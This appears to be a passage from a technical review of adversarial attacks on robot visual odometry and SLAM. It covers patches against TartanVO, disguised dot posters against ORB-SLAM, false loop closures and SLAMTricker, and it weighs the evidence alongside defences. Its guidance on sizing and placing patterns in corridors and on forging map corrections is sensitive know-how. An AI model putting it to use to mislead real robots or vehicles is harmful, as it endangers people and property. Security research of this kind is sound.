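All earlier rotations affect the direction of each new step. A rotation error therefore changes the direction of every later step, while a translation error is added to the sum only once.

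Suppose that the parcel robot moves 100 steps of 10 centimetres, and that each estimated step is wrong by about 1 centimetre along the corridor. If the errors are independent, some are too long and others too short, and they mostly cancel. Their typical sum grows with the square root of the number of steps, to about 10 centimetres. If every step is 1 centimetre too long, nothing cancels and the error reaches 1 metre. With a constant bias $b$ and independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared error is

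$$\mathbb E[e_n^2]=n^2b^2+n\sigma^2$$

so after 100 steps a bias of one millimetre does as much harm as noise of one centimetre.

Heading errors accumulate in the same way, but their effect is worse. An independent error of 0.1 degrees per step would put the robot about 10 centimetres to the side after the same 10 metres, while a constant 0.1 degrees in one direction would put it about 88 centimetres to the side. Because the heading error keeps growing, doubling the distance roughly quadruples the sideways error. On the robot's camera, a turn of 0.1 degrees shifts the image by two-thirds of a pixel, a flow error few people would notice in any single frame.

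An attacker gains little from a pattern that produces large errors in random directions. The pattern must push each motion estimate in the same direction, even as the robot's view of the pattern changes. A patch that pushes the estimates left during the first half of an approach and right during the second may leave almost no error at the end.

Before anyone tried this with a patch, Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022) attacked single pairs of images in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*. They changed the pixels of recorded KITTI drives very slightly and fed the result to SC-Depth, a network that estimates motion from two frames. When they only tried to make the output wrong, rotation errors roughly tripled at the highest strength they used, 16 brightness levels out of 255. When they tried to reverse every estimated turn, rotation errors rose about eighteenfold at four levels.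 Even a change of one level put false loops into the estimated route. Reversing the turns does so much damage because the errors on a long bend all have the same sign. Making the estimated motion run backward was harder, and at four levels the translation error slightly more than doubled.

A poster could not reproduce this attack. Chawla and colleagues computed a separate change for each pair of frames, so the same frame could be altered differently as the second of one pair and the first of the next. They also had access to every pixel. The study showed that errors in single steps can distort a whole trajectory, but it left open whether a fixed pattern could cause those errors.

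### One patch for a whole trajectory

Nemcovsky and colleagues took up that question in 2022, in the first study to place adversarial patches in a scene to mislead visual odometry. Their attack is white-box and targets TartanVO. Instead of the error in each step, the optimiser maximises the distance between where the model puts the camera and where the camera really is. For a stretch of $l$ steps starting at frame $i$, that distance is

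$$d_{i,l}(P)=\left\lVert \hat{\mathbf p}_{i\to i+l}(P)-\mathbf p_{i\to i+l}\right\rVert$$

where $P$ is the patch and the hat marks the model's estimate. Errors that cancel along the way earn nothing under this measure. To compute the gradient, the software works backwards through the chain of motions, both networks and the homography that places the patch in each frame.

Nemcovsky and colleagues tried two ways of adding these distances up. The first uses only stretches that begin at the start of the flight:

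$$\ell_{\text{start}}=\sum_{l=1}^{L} d_{0,l}$$

The second also includes stretches that begin later, and averages over all stretches of the same length. The first worked better on the flights used for training, and the second worked better on new ones. This makes sense because a stretch beginning halfway through a training flight resembles a new flight with a different starting point.

A patch fitted to a single trajectory requires the attacker to know exactly how the robot will move. A *universal* patch is optimised over many trajectories in the hope that it will also work on others. Universal patches are the more relevant threat to a delivery robot, which never takes exactly the same path twice.

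The simulated test used a drone in a city, where tall buildings make satellite positioning unreliable. The patch was a 30-metre square on the side of a building. The drone made 100 flights from ten starting points, and each flight was about 10 metres long and contained 60 frames. The drone started roughly 50 metres from the wall and almost directly in front of it, and the patch filled 22.2% of the image on average. To test on unseen flights, the researchers held out all the flights from one starting point at a time.

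| Patch in simulation | Average share of image | Deviation after 10 m | Compared with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to each trajectory separately | 22.2% | 103% of distance | 399% |
| Universal, tested on its training flights | 22.2% | 80% | 311% |
| Universal, unseen flights | 22.2% | 61% | 237% |
| Universal, unseen flights, 22.5 m square | 10.2% | 48% | 184% |
| Universal, unseen flights, 18.75 m square | 7.5% | 31% | 120% |

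A deviation of 103% means that after 10 metres of flight the estimated position was on average 10.3 metres from the true one. Assuming that the drone had never left its starting point would have been slightly more accurate. But the ratios in the table imply that the error was already about 26% without an attack, or 2.6 metres in 10, which is far above TartanVO's drift on KITTI. The results therefore don't show how the attack would affect an accurate estimate.

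"No attack" here means a plain black panel in place of the pattern. A white panel and random patterns gave slightly lower errors, so the ratios would be a little higher with either as the baseline. Shuffling the pixels of the best universal patch removed its effect. The shuffled patch had the same colours and area, so the harm came from how the pixels were arranged.

Nemcovsky and colleagues gave the model the true length of each step, reasoning that a vehicle usually knows its speed reasonably well, so the patch could change only the estimated directions. If every step in a straight flight is off by the same angle $\theta$, the deviation as a fraction of distance is $2\sin(\theta/2)$. A 61% deviation then corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees, compared with 15 degrees for the clean error. The actual errors were surely less regular, so these angles are only a rough guide. If a robot also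 had to estimate its speed from the camera, an attacker could distort that estimate too.

The flights counted as unseen because their starting points were new, but the building, wall, distance and general direction of flight were the same as in training. Nobody tested the patch on a different street, so the result supports claims only about an attacker who has collected footage of a place and waits for a robot to pass through it.

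### Why the patch has to be large

The effect shrinks quickly as the patch gets smaller. The largest patch added 35 percentage points of deviation over the clean error, the middle one about 22, and the smallest only about 5. Most of the drop from 22 to 5 points came from reducing the patch's share of the image from 10.2% to 7.5%.

A pattern would have to be large to fill these shares of the image in the parcel robot's corridor, assuming the robot's camera has the same proportions as the simulated one. A notice half a metre square, seen head-on, fills 7.5% of the image only from about 1.3 metres away. A poster two metres square on the end wall fills 10% from about 4.5 metres and 22% from about 3 metres. On a side wall, the same poster would fill less of the image because the camera would see it at a slant. The natural place for such a pattern is therefore a surface the robot drives towards,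 such as a lift door or the end of a corridor, where the attack has only a few metres to build up a bias.

Earlier research on optical flow helps explain why these patches need to be large. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) found that a small patch could ruin the flow far outside its own area in networks that squeeze the whole image into a compact code and expand it again. Networks that start from a shrunken copy of the image and refine the flow at each larger size were not strongly affected. TartanVO's flow network, PWC-Net, is of the second kind, so a patch against TartanVO probably has to produce much of its effect within its own outline, by creating false flow over an area large enough to sway the pose network, although Nemcovsky and colleagues did not report the flow errors separately.

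*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) traced patch attacks on these networks to the *aperture problem*. Someone looking at a moving striped cloth through a small hole can see it move across the stripes but can't detect movement along them. The network has the same trouble with a pattern that looks similar at several nearby positions, because more than one motion fits the images equally well. The study also found that the damage depends heavily on where the patch sits, and that regions with fast apparent motion are especially vulnerable. Nemcovsky and colleagues used one fixed location for their patch and suggested that choosing the location carefully could make the attack stronger. For a robot moving forward, nearby things at the edges of the view have the fastest apparent motion, which might offset some of the disadvantage of putting a patch on a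 side wall.

### A patch pasted into real footage

For the test with real images, Nemcovsky and colleagues digitally edited the patch into the drone footage from the indoor arena. A motion-capture system recorded the drone's true path over 48 flights of 45 frames each, at about one metre per second. The average flight covered only 1.56 metres, and the patch filled 8.8% of the image on average.

A patch fitted to each flight produced a deviation of 34% of the distance, or 231% of the clean error. The universal patch produced 22% on its training flights and 19% on unseen ones, where the deviation was 128% of the clean error. At the end of an unseen flight, the model was wrong by about 23 centimetres without the attack and about 30 centimetres with it, so the patch added 6 or 7 centimetres, or about 4 percentage points of deviation. Going by the two smaller sizes in the table, a simulated patch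 filling 8.8% of the image would have added roughly 13 percentage points, so size explains only part of the weaker effect. The flights were also much shorter, so the errors may have had less chance to build up. The researchers expected a larger patch to do more damage in the arena too, but did not test one there.

The stated geometry also makes it unclear how large the printed patch would need to be. A patch measuring 1.92 by 1.24 metres, seen from 7.2 metres through a lens with an 82.6-degree horizontal view, should fill about 2% of the image, but the reported share at the start of the flights is 6.8%. One of the measurements must be wrong. If the patch size is wrong, the patch would have to be nearly twice as wide and nearly twice as tall as stated.

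The test shows that TartanVO's weakness extends beyond rendered cities, since the model made larger errors on footage with a real lens, real lighting and the jitter of a real drone. The attack is *physically realisable*, because a screen or a printed banner could carry the pattern. However, despite the word "physical" in the paper's title, Nemcovsky and colleagues did not demonstrate the attack physically, as no camera recorded the pattern.

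A printed patch would differ from the inserted one. The insertion method matched the brightness of black and white ink but did not model how the printer would reproduce the colours. It added no blur or sensor noise to the pattern, so the patch stayed sharp even when the rest of a frame was blurred. A large printed pattern could also make the camera change its exposure, altering the whole image. However, all the flights started within 8.5 degrees of straight ahead, and the comparison with physical captures in *AdvScene* suggests that pasting is most reliable at such angles. A printed patch would probably have some effect in the same arena, but the measured margin is a few centimetres over a metre and a half, and modest losses in printing could remove it.

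### Newer models and attempts to harden them

It is still unknown whether the 2022 result holds for newer odometry networks. Xie, Liao and colleagues (2023) returned to the subject in *Universal Adversarial Attacks for Visual Odometry Systems*, but most of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns related systems.

In the closest study, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms*, Gkeka, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked GCN-SLAM, which uses a neural network to find features and ORB-SLAM2 for everything else. They had no access to that network, so they computed their perturbations on an unrelated image classifier and added them to recorded indoor footage. In one recording, a moderate perturbation left 76% of the frames without a pose. In another, filmed around a desk full of objects, the system lost no frames at any strength. When they confined the perturbation to detected objects,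 the system lost no frames of the first recording at a strength of 0.10, 76% at 0.15 and none at 0.30. These erratic results suggest that the attack works by occasionally breaking the tracking, rather than by introducing a steady bias that the robot's software never detects.

Other studies each test part of what the 2022 attack combined. In *Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks*, You, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attached nine infrared lamps to a moving plate and varied their brightness from frame to frame. Flow networks rely on a surface keeping the same brightness between frames, so the flicker disrupts their estimates. This physical attack on optical flow used light that people can't see, but it was designed to hide the plate from a watching camera, and the study did not test odometry. *Gradient based adversarial attacks on deep lidar odometry* (2025)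 applied a similar idea to learned odometry that uses laser scans. Adding points to consecutive scans from recorded drives significantly reduced the odometry's accuracy.

A patch may do less harm to current designs than to TartanVO, which uses only two frames at a time and retains nothing from earlier ones. *Extending Deep Event Visual Odometry with Sparse Point-Cloud Export* (2026) describes a more recent type of system, built for cameras that register changes in brightness. It tracks small fragments of the scene, refines the matches repeatedly, and then adjusts the poses and the 3D structure together. A false motion on a poster would have to agree with the geometry of several frames, and matches from the rest of the room could outweigh it. Cioffi and Scaramuzza's hybrid of ORB-SLAM3 and a flow network has a similar safeguard, because it weights each match by the network's confidence. But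 the network also produces that confidence, so an attacker with white-box access could optimise a patch to produce flow that is both wrong and confident. No published test settles whether these safeguards would outweigh that weakness.

There is also little evidence on whether attacks carry over from one model to another. Chawla and colleagues ran their altered images through two other pose networks. The untargeted changes had no effect, while the targeted ones added drift but no longer changed the overall shape of the route. A newer family of models recovers camera poses from whole sets of images at once. Attacks on these models, including *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025), rely on a different principle, which a later section explains.

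Defences have focused on other tasks. The visual defences in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) protect classification, detection, tracking and segmentation, but the survey has no category for odometry. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) includes optical flow, but its attack makes small changes across the whole frame and recomputes them for each pair of frames, as Chawla and colleagues did. A large, conspicuous patch is a different problem because its designer does not need to keep the changes small.

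*LBDU-VIO* (2026), which combines a camera with motion sensors and learns how much weight to give each, comes closest to testing resistance to bias. The experiment shifted the images from a recorded drone flight sideways by up to 10 pixels over five seconds, and repeated this every 15 seconds. At the recording's 20 frames per second, the shift amounts to a tenth of a pixel per frame, always in the same direction. The system's median orientation error was 1.38 degrees, against 1.78 for a competing method. This test is easier than a patch attack, because a patch would distort only part of the image and an attacker could tune it to the system's learned weighting.

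## Repeated texture that breaks feature matching in SLAM

Corner-based systems such as ORB-SLAM3 recognise a point in a new image by its appearance, which stops working when many points in view look the same. The method used on TartanVO doesn't apply to these systems because they contain no neural network for an attacker to optimise against.

### Why look-alike points are hard to match

ORB-SLAM finds corners with a test called FAST, which compares a pixel with a ring of 16 pixels around it. If a long enough stretch of the ring is clearly brighter or clearly darker than the centre, the pixel counts as a corner. Mur-Artal and colleagues run the test on eight versions of the image, each 1.2 times smaller than the one before, so that the software can still match a spot after the robot moves closer. The software describes each corner with a string of bits called a descriptor. Each bit records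 which of two nearby pixels is brighter, and the software compares two descriptors by counting the bits that differ.

To find a map point in a new frame, the software searches near the point's predicted position and picks the corner whose descriptor differs from the point's in the fewest bits. It skips the point if the viewing direction is more than 60 degrees from the usual one, or if the distance has changed too much for the descriptor to be reliable.

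A poster covered in small, identical, high-contrast dots produces many corners with nearly identical descriptors. If the dots appear 6 pixels apart and the software searches within 15 pixels of the predicted position, about 20 dots fall inside the search circle. The prediction may well be accurate enough to identify the right one, but the software chooses by descriptor, so sensor noise determines which of the 20 matches best. A random choice would be right 5% of the time. Some matchers reject a match when the second-best candidate is almost as good. They would discard most of the dots, which is safer, but the dots would still have used up part of the software's limited number of corners.

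ORB-SLAM's grid limits how many corners one poster can provide. A half-metre poster two metres away covers about 3% of a 640-by-480 image, so in an evenly textured scene it would provide about 30 corners out of 1,000. In a bare corridor, where some grid cells are empty, the software adjusts how many corners it keeps in the others, so the poster could provide a large share of the corners the robot tracks.

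### How RANSAC removes wrong matches

*Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) introduced RANSAC, the standard way to get a good estimate when many of the measurements are bad. The software picks a few matches at random, just enough to compute a camera motion, and counts how many of the other matches fit that motion within a set tolerance. It repeats this many times and keeps the motion that fits the most matches. Then it discards the matches that don't fit and recomputes the motion from the rest. For a calibrated camera, five matches are enough to compute the motion between two images, apart from its scale.

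If a share $w$ of the matches is good, a sample of $s$ matches contains only good ones with probability $w^s$. The chance that $N$ samples in a row each contain at least one bad match is $(1-w^s)^N$. To find an all-good sample with probability $p$, the software therefore needs

$$N=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-w^s)}$$

samples. For $p=0.99$ and $s=5$, this comes to 146 samples when half the matches are good, about 1,900 when 30% are good, and about 14,400 when a fifth are good. A tutorial in *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine* (2012) adds that many implementations multiply $N$ by ten to be safe. Software that expects half the matches to be good would then draw 1,460 samples. If only a fifth were good, it would find an all-good sample just 37% of the time. Repeated texture can thus make the estimate slower or less reliable even if the wrong matches have nothing in common.

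ORB-SLAM uses RANSAC only to start a map, to relocalise after losing track, and to check a loop. During normal tracking, it relies on the predicted pose and on the function $\rho$, which limits the influence of matches that disagree with the rest. Both approaches assume that wrong matches will not agree with one another.

### Wrong matches that agree

Suppose a frame gives 100 matches, of which 30 are good, 35 fit the same false motion, and 35 are scattered at random. A sample of five will come entirely from the false group about twice as often as from the good one, since $(35/30)^5\approx2.2$. RANSAC will choose the false motion because more matches fit it. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because it only makes RANSAC more likely to find the larger group.

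*Estimation Contracts for Outlier-Robust Geometric Perception* (Carlone, 2022) describes a general limit on estimation. Standard robust methods can often find the right answer when most measurements are wrong at random, but when an adversary controls the majority, the wrong measurements can agree on any answer. This can also happen without an attacker, for example when a large moving object fills most of the camera's view. For such cases, Carlone proposes an estimator that returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which should be close to the truth. Places that look alike cause a similar problem for whole maps. In *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models*, Lajoie, Hu and colleagues (2018) found many wrong measurements that agree with one another.

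A regular pattern can produce this agreement because it looks almost the same after a shift of one dot. If the dots on the side wall of the parcel robot's corridor are spaced by roughly the distance the robot travels between frames, each dot appears where its neighbour was one frame earlier, and the wall seems to stand still. The corridor has only a few door frames and signs that can reveal the robot's real motion, whereas a furnished office would have hundreds of ordinary corners, outnumbering the dots.

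An attacker can also make feature matches agree on a false motion by moving the pattern itself. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori shifted the content of a patch in a fixed direction in simulation, causing serious errors in feature-based odometry. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks...*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues used projected video against simulated drones running ORB-SLAM3. In these attacks, the software can match every feature correctly and still get the robot's motion wrong, because it assumes the features are stationary.

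### Hiding the dots in a poster

*Adversary is on the Road* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) reports the most extensive tests of repeated texture. Its attack, AoR, began with an undisguised dot pattern beside a road. A car running ORB-SLAM2 failed to match the corners inside the pattern but correctly matched those elsewhere in the image. To test random texture, the researchers altered randomly chosen pixels in the driving images. The detector rarely selected these pixels, and the map did not change.

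The attacker in this study has grey-box knowledge. They know that the victim uses a common type of visual SLAM, and they can rent or buy the same hardware and record the location in advance. They cannot see the victim's images or settings.

To disguise the dots, Chen, Wang and colleagues use a technique similar to software that repaints a photograph in the style of a famous artist. A neural network produces the poster by minimising

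$$L=\alpha L_c+\beta L_f+\gamma L_e$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The content term $L_c$ keeps the large shapes close to those of an ordinary advertisement, while $L_f$ pulls the fine texture towards the dot pattern. The environment term $L_e$ uses the images recorded on site. It favours posters that change how a neural network responds to the scene but look similar from one frame to the next. The training images cover different times of day and weather, and the researchers warp them to imitate other routes past the poster. Posters made without the on-site step had only a slight effect.

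None of these terms measures the robot's position error. Nemcovsky and colleagues optimised their patches to maximise drift, whereas the AoR posters only have to produce features that the detector picks up and the matcher pairs incorrectly. The attacker therefore doesn't need to run the victim's software during optimisation, but also can't choose the direction of the error.

The study tested five systems: ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3, DynaSLAM, pl-SVO and SVO Pro. The first three share the same kind of corner detection, so the systems are less varied than their number suggests. DynaSLAM also removes moving objects from the image, but this does not protect against a stationary poster. The two SVO systems partly rely on comparing pixel brightness directly, and pl-SVO tracks lines as well as points.

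### What the posters did to the position estimate

Chen, Wang and colleagues placed printed posters in front of a real car on routes of 20 to 80 metres and a wheeled robot on routes of 5 to 20 metres. They also edited patches into public driving recordings. The table gives some of the root-mean-square position errors, in metres, without and with the attack.

| Test | ORB-SLAM3 | DynaSLAM | SVO Pro |
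|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, corridor | 1.52 → 7.02 | 1.98 → 5.77 | 5.39 → 9.16 |
| Real robot, office | 1.37 → 3.26 | 1.60 → 4.08 | 4.07 → 7.59 |
| Real car, campus | 10.17 → 14.40 | 11.85 → 20.36 | 15.28 → 20.30 |
| Real car, rural area | 13.92 → 25.40 | 13.03 → lost track | 12.03 → 25.64 |
| Edited recording, KITTI city drive | 3.37 → 14.50 | 3.25 → 23.20 | 14.77 → 21.82 |
| Edited recording, countryside | 3.22 → 11.59 | 5.63 → 17.29 | 12.49 → lost track |

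In the physical corridor test, ORB-SLAM3 kept placing the moving robot at the same spot during the attack. The wagon-wheel effect would produce this error, although the researchers attribute it only to mismatches in general. For comparison, an estimate that stayed at the starting point throughout a straight 20-metre run would have a root-mean-square error of about 11.5 metres. In a separate test, a robot steering by the false estimates turned towards the corridor wall.

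Some errors are very large even without an attack. ORB-SLAM3's clean error on the car ranged from 7.55 to 13.92 metres, or at least 9% of the distance on routes no longer than 80 metres. Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, measured clean errors of 0.01 to 0.13 metres for the same software on short benchmark recordings, but their cameras measured depth or worked in stereo, which makes the task easier. The AoR study's clean KITTI error of 3.37 metres is almost exactly what Mur-Artal and colleagues reported for the original single-camera ORB-SLAM on that recording. The software was therefore probably set up properly, and the large errors on the car probably came from its camera, calibration or routes.

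The size of the errors without an attack weakens the safety argument. Chen, Wang and colleagues point out that errors above 13 metres under attack are dangerous because a traffic lane is less than 3.7 metres wide. But the clean errors also exceed that width, so no car could have driven safely on those estimates either. The indoor robot gives better evidence, although its clean error of 1.5 metres is still large in a corridor less than three metres wide.

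The figure in the abstract, errors of "up to 713%", comes from the edited recordings. It matches DynaSLAM's result on KITTI, where the error rose from 3.25 metres to 23.20, which is 7.13 times as large. The attack in that recording lasted 40 seconds, much longer than a car would normally take to pass one billboard. In the main indoor tests, the largest ratio was 4.6, for ORB-SLAM3 in the corridor. On the car, the attack raised ORB-SLAM3's errors by 42% to 82%.

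Across the main tests, the systems lost track in 3 of 25 cases on the car, 3 of 25 on the robot and 7 of 25 in the edited recordings. ORB-SLAM3 never lost track, but that isn't necessarily an advantage. A robot can stop and relocalise when it loses track, whereas nothing prompts it to do so when its position estimate is continuous but wrong.

In the road tests, posters about 75 and 100 centimetres across caused large errors. Posters about 50 centimetres across caused much smaller errors, even when several of them covered the same total area as larger ones. Posters to the side of the car caused larger errors than posters straight ahead, probably because things at the edge of the view move faster across the image. A corner-based system therefore seems vulnerable along the whole length of a corridor, whereas the patches against TartanVO would work best on the end wall.

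Lighting affected the error less with the attack than without it. With ORB-SLAM3, the error under attack was between 14.4 and 15.7 metres in dim, moderate and bright light, while the error without the attack fell from 9.34 metres in dim light to 3.45 in bright light. Rain and traffic made the estimate worse even without the attack, which hid much of the attack's effect. With more than ten moving objects, the error was already 13.20 metres, and the poster raised it to only 14.05. In heavy rain, three of the five systems lost track without the attack, and the other two lost track once the poster was added.

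### A defence that looks for dense texture

Chen, Wang and colleagues also built a defence. Its first stage measures how strongly each pixel differs from its neighbours, relative to its own brightness. A disguised poster shows up in this measure as unusually dense texture, even if it looks ordinary to a person. The second stage uses a small variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal textures. When it reconstructs part of a scene badly, the software raises an alarm.

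The third stage changes the pose optimisation. For a match with squared error $E$, the new penalty is

$$\left(\frac{r}{\mu}\right)^2\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\mu}{r}\right)^2E\right)$$

where $r$ is a reliability score and $\mu$ a constant. Differentiating with respect to $E$ gives the weight of the match, $1/(1+(\mu/r)^2E)$. A match that misses by two pixels, so that $E=4$, keeps half its weight if $r/\mu$ is 2 but only a fifth if $r/\mu$ is 1. The aim is to give corners in dense texture less influence than corners in sparser areas. The paper says that $r$ rises with the density of the surrounding features, which would do the opposite, so that sentence is presumably a slip.

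A more serious limitation is that when $E$ is close to zero, the weight is close to 1 whatever the reliability score. If the poster's matches have already pulled the pose towards a false motion that fits them well, they keep nearly all their influence, while the correct matches have large errors. The penalty should therefore work better against scattered mismatches than against many mismatches that fit the same false motion.

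In a test on 100 real driving scenes, the detector flagged 36 of the 38 attacks and raised no false alarms in the other 62. With so few scenes, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would be a nuisance for a delivery robot that passes posters all day. None of the five systems lost track with the defence running. The table shows how far the defence reduced ORB-SLAM3's errors, in metres. The attack appears twice because the researchers reported it in both the main tests and the defence tests.

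| Place | No attack | Attack, main tests | Attack, defence tests | Attack with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre, real car | 9.92 | 14.22 | 17.37 | 10.24 |
| Parking garage, real car | 7.55 | 13.09 | 13.30 | 7.02 |
| Corridor, real robot | 1.52 | 7.02 | 7.64 | 4.77 |
| Library, real robot | 2.59 | 5.81 | 10.31 | 5.79 |
| KITTI, edited recording | 3.37 | 14.50 | 14.50 | 4.15 |

The defence brought the errors for the car and the KITTI recording close to their clean levels. It helped much less indoors, where the corridor error remained three times the clean level, probably because a bare corridor has few other corners for the software to use once it discounts those on the poster.

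The errors in the two attack columns should be similar, but in the library they differ by 4.5 metres, nearly as much as the defence appears to reduce the error. For pl-SVO in the parking garage, the error under attack was 4.09 metres in the defence tests, far below the error of 13.32 metres without an attack in the main tests. Conditions must have varied a lot between runs, and the tables don't include a measure of that variation. The comparisons on recordings don't have this problem, since every run uses the same images.

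The study did not test attacks designed to evade the defence. Chen, Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could design posters that imitate ordinary textures more closely, and they suggest retraining the detector in response. Such posters would have to contain less of the dense texture that supplies the false corners. With fewer false corners, the attack might fail on a busy street but could still work in a bare corridor.

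### Neural feature detectors

Many newer systems replace the hand-designed corner test and descriptor with a neural network, which can help in bad weather. When Hefny and colleagues added simulated rain of 200 millimetres an hour to a driving recording, matching with ORB features failed completely, while the neural detector SuperPoint still tracked its features for about five frames on average. A network also gives an attacker gradients to work with, but some hand-designed methods can provide them too. *A survey on Kornia* (2020), which describes a software library for computer vision, used gradients to alter images and force chosen matches with the hand-designed SIFT descriptor.

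A plain chessboard can disrupt SuperPoint's feature matching more than patches optimised from scratch. Pao, Lai and Lin (2024), in *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, edited pairs of patches into photographs of flat scenes taken from different angles, aiming to make the software match the first patch in one view with the second patch in the other. Without patches, the software recovered the change of viewpoint to within three pixels in 51% of cases. A plain chessboard reduced this to 39%, and a chessboard refined with gradient-based optimisation reduced it to 33%. Patches optimised from scratch left it at 48% or higher. SuperPoint responds strongly to chessboards because its training began with synthetic shapes that include similar patterns.

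The chessboard's effect survived moderate enlargement or shrinking in the image, but disappeared when its squares were twice or half the intended size. A robot driving towards such a pattern would therefore be affected only over a limited range of distances. Pao and colleagues also found only a small effect on SIFT and did not test the learned matchers that often accompany SuperPoint.

In the 2025 black-box study by Gkeka and colleagues, the digital changes to recorded images also caused large position errors in GCN-SLAM. In a recording of a room, a perturbation of strength 0.10 raised the average error from 0.16 to 0.63 metres. Altering only 39% of the frames still raised it to 0.61 metres. When the researchers altered the depth images that the system also uses, it failed to estimate any poses.

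The same perturbations disrupted DXSLAM, another system with a neural detector. In one recording, the share of frames without a pose rose from 9% to 98.5%. But DXSLAM also had trouble with several clean recordings, and in one of them a weak perturbation reduced the share from 52% to 16%. Gkeka and colleagues did not compare their perturbations with random noise of equal strength, so it is unclear how much of the disruption came from the adversarial design.

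Their explanation also implies that the effect would be hard to reproduce with a poster. The added noise differs in every frame, so the network finds features in different places each time and the matches fail. The targeted attack used a randomly chosen wrong label for each frame, and it became weaker when the researchers used the same label throughout. A printed pattern can't change between frames, so it would have to confuse the matching through repetition, as the AoR posters do. No one has yet tested such a poster on a complete SLAM system with a neural detector.

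## False place recognition and forged map corrections

Repeated texture within one poster causes wrong matches between neighbouring frames. Two copies of a poster in different parts of a building can do more damage, because the software may treat the two places as one and adjust its map to fit. A single error of this kind, called a false loop closure, can displace many poses that the software had estimated accurately.

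### How one closure moves a whole map

To close a loop, the software treats the map as a *pose graph*, in which links join the stored poses. Most links record the measured motion between nearby poses. A closure adds a link between two poses from different times. The links never agree perfectly, so the optimiser looks for the poses that make the total squared disagreement as small as possible. On a straight corridor, where only the distance $x$ matters, four steps and one closure give the cost

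$$C=\sum_{i=1}^{4}(x_i-x_{i-1}-m_i)^2+(x_4-x_0-z)^2$$

where $m_i$ is the measured length of step $i$ and $z$ is the distance between the two poses according to the closure. Distances are in metres, and every link has the same weight.

Suppose the parcel robot drives 10 metres down the corridor and 10 metres back, and its odometry records steps of 5.2, 5.2, −5 and −5 metres. Odometry alone places the robot 0.4 metres from its starting point. The software then correctly recognises the starting point, so $z=0$. The least-squares solution divides the 0.4 metres equally among the five links, which reduces the final error to 0.08 metres.

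Now suppose the robot drives 20 metres in one direction, with four accurate steps of 5 metres, and the software mistakes the far end for the starting point. Again $z=0$, but the disagreement is now 20 metres. The optimiser divides it by five as before, so every step shrinks from 5 metres to 1:

| Pose | $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 0 m | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
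| After the false closure | 0 m | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m |

The error that the optimiser minimises falls from 400 to 80, so by that measure the map has improved. If the software gives the closure ten times the weight of an odometry link, the last pose ends up only 49 centimetres from the first. In a real map the links also include headings, so a false closure can rotate and fold the route as well as shorten it.

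Rejecting every doubtful loop closure also causes errors. *Combining Visual and Spatial Appearance* describes a robot that misses a true closure, maps a familiar area again in the wrong place, and accumulates error without limit. ORB-SLAM's requirements for accepting a closure are already strict, and *Why ORB-SLAM is missing commonly occurring loop closures?* found that it frequently misses a large fraction of the true closures in public recordings. Relaxing those requirements can make it accept false closures. In *Augmenting Visual SLAM with Wi-Fi Sensing For Indoor Applications* (2019), ORB-SLAM closed false loops in two real halls when it needed only 10 or 15 consistent matches to accept a closure.

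### The same poster in two places

Ordinary posters can cause a false loop closure. In *Towards Accurate Loop Closure Detection in Semantic SLAM* (2023), a person carried a camera through two adjacent offices that had posters with the same content on their walls. ORB-SLAM2 and ORB-SLAM3 both closed a false loop, and their estimated routes cut through walls. This was a physical test of a new loop detector, not an attack, and no robot acted on the estimates.

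Ikram, Khaliq and colleagues had already exploited this weakness in *Perceptual Aliasing++* (2022). They put the same simple, highly textured patch in different places to make ORB-SLAM mistake one place for another. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (Malone, Claxton and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a black-box attack that works with a physical or digital patch and is highly effective at creating false loop closures. Xu and colleagues add that the patch passed all of ORB-SLAM's geometric checks indoors.

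A false match between two copies of a flat poster passes the geometric check because their points have the same arrangement, so the matches fit a single transformation very well. RANSAC finds no outliers to remove, since each match joins two images of the same printed detail. Waiting for three consistent candidates doesn't help either, because a poster can easily stay in view that long. These checks establish that the camera has seen the same pattern twice, which identifies a place only if the pattern exists nowhere else. In a bare corridor, the poster may also supply most of the corners in both views, so the retrieval step rates the two images as similar.

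Ikram and colleagues proposed giving "friendly" robots a database of attacked images so that they could reject loop closures caused by the patch. This would suit an attacker who wants to protect their own robots from the patches they put up, but it would not help a robot that encounters a pattern missing from the database.

### SLAMTricker's four attacks

*SLAMTricker*, which Xu and colleagues presented at the ACSAC security conference in 2025, combines false closures with three other attacks. Each exploits a different step of visual SLAM:

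- A *pose deviation* attack shifts most of the matched features in the same direction over many frames, and the tracking module shifts its pose estimate to fit.
- A *relocalisation* attack hides features until too few matches remain for tracking.
- A *map-point manipulation* attack hides good points for long enough that local mapping deletes them, or adds stable false features that local mapping turns into new points.
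- An *illusion-creating* attack adds the same features to two places, so that the software closes a false loop.

Xu and colleagues also considered preventing true closures, but judged this difficult because the robot usually gets further chances to recognise the place.

An object does far more harm at some points on a route than at others, so SLAMTricker first searches images that the attacker has collected there. For every map point in a frame, it counts how many other map points appear close by. Points with many neighbours are good targets because one object can affect all of them at once. The *attack ratio* is the share of such points:

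$$R=\frac{\text{map points in dense clusters}}{\text{all map points in the frame}}$$

In one keyframe from a recorded motorway drive, 20 of 56 points lay in clusters that two objects could cover, a ratio of 0.357. Each attack has additional criteria. To create an illusion, the software looks for two distant keyframes that already share many matches, but too few to cause a loop closure, so the attacker has to supply only the missing matches.

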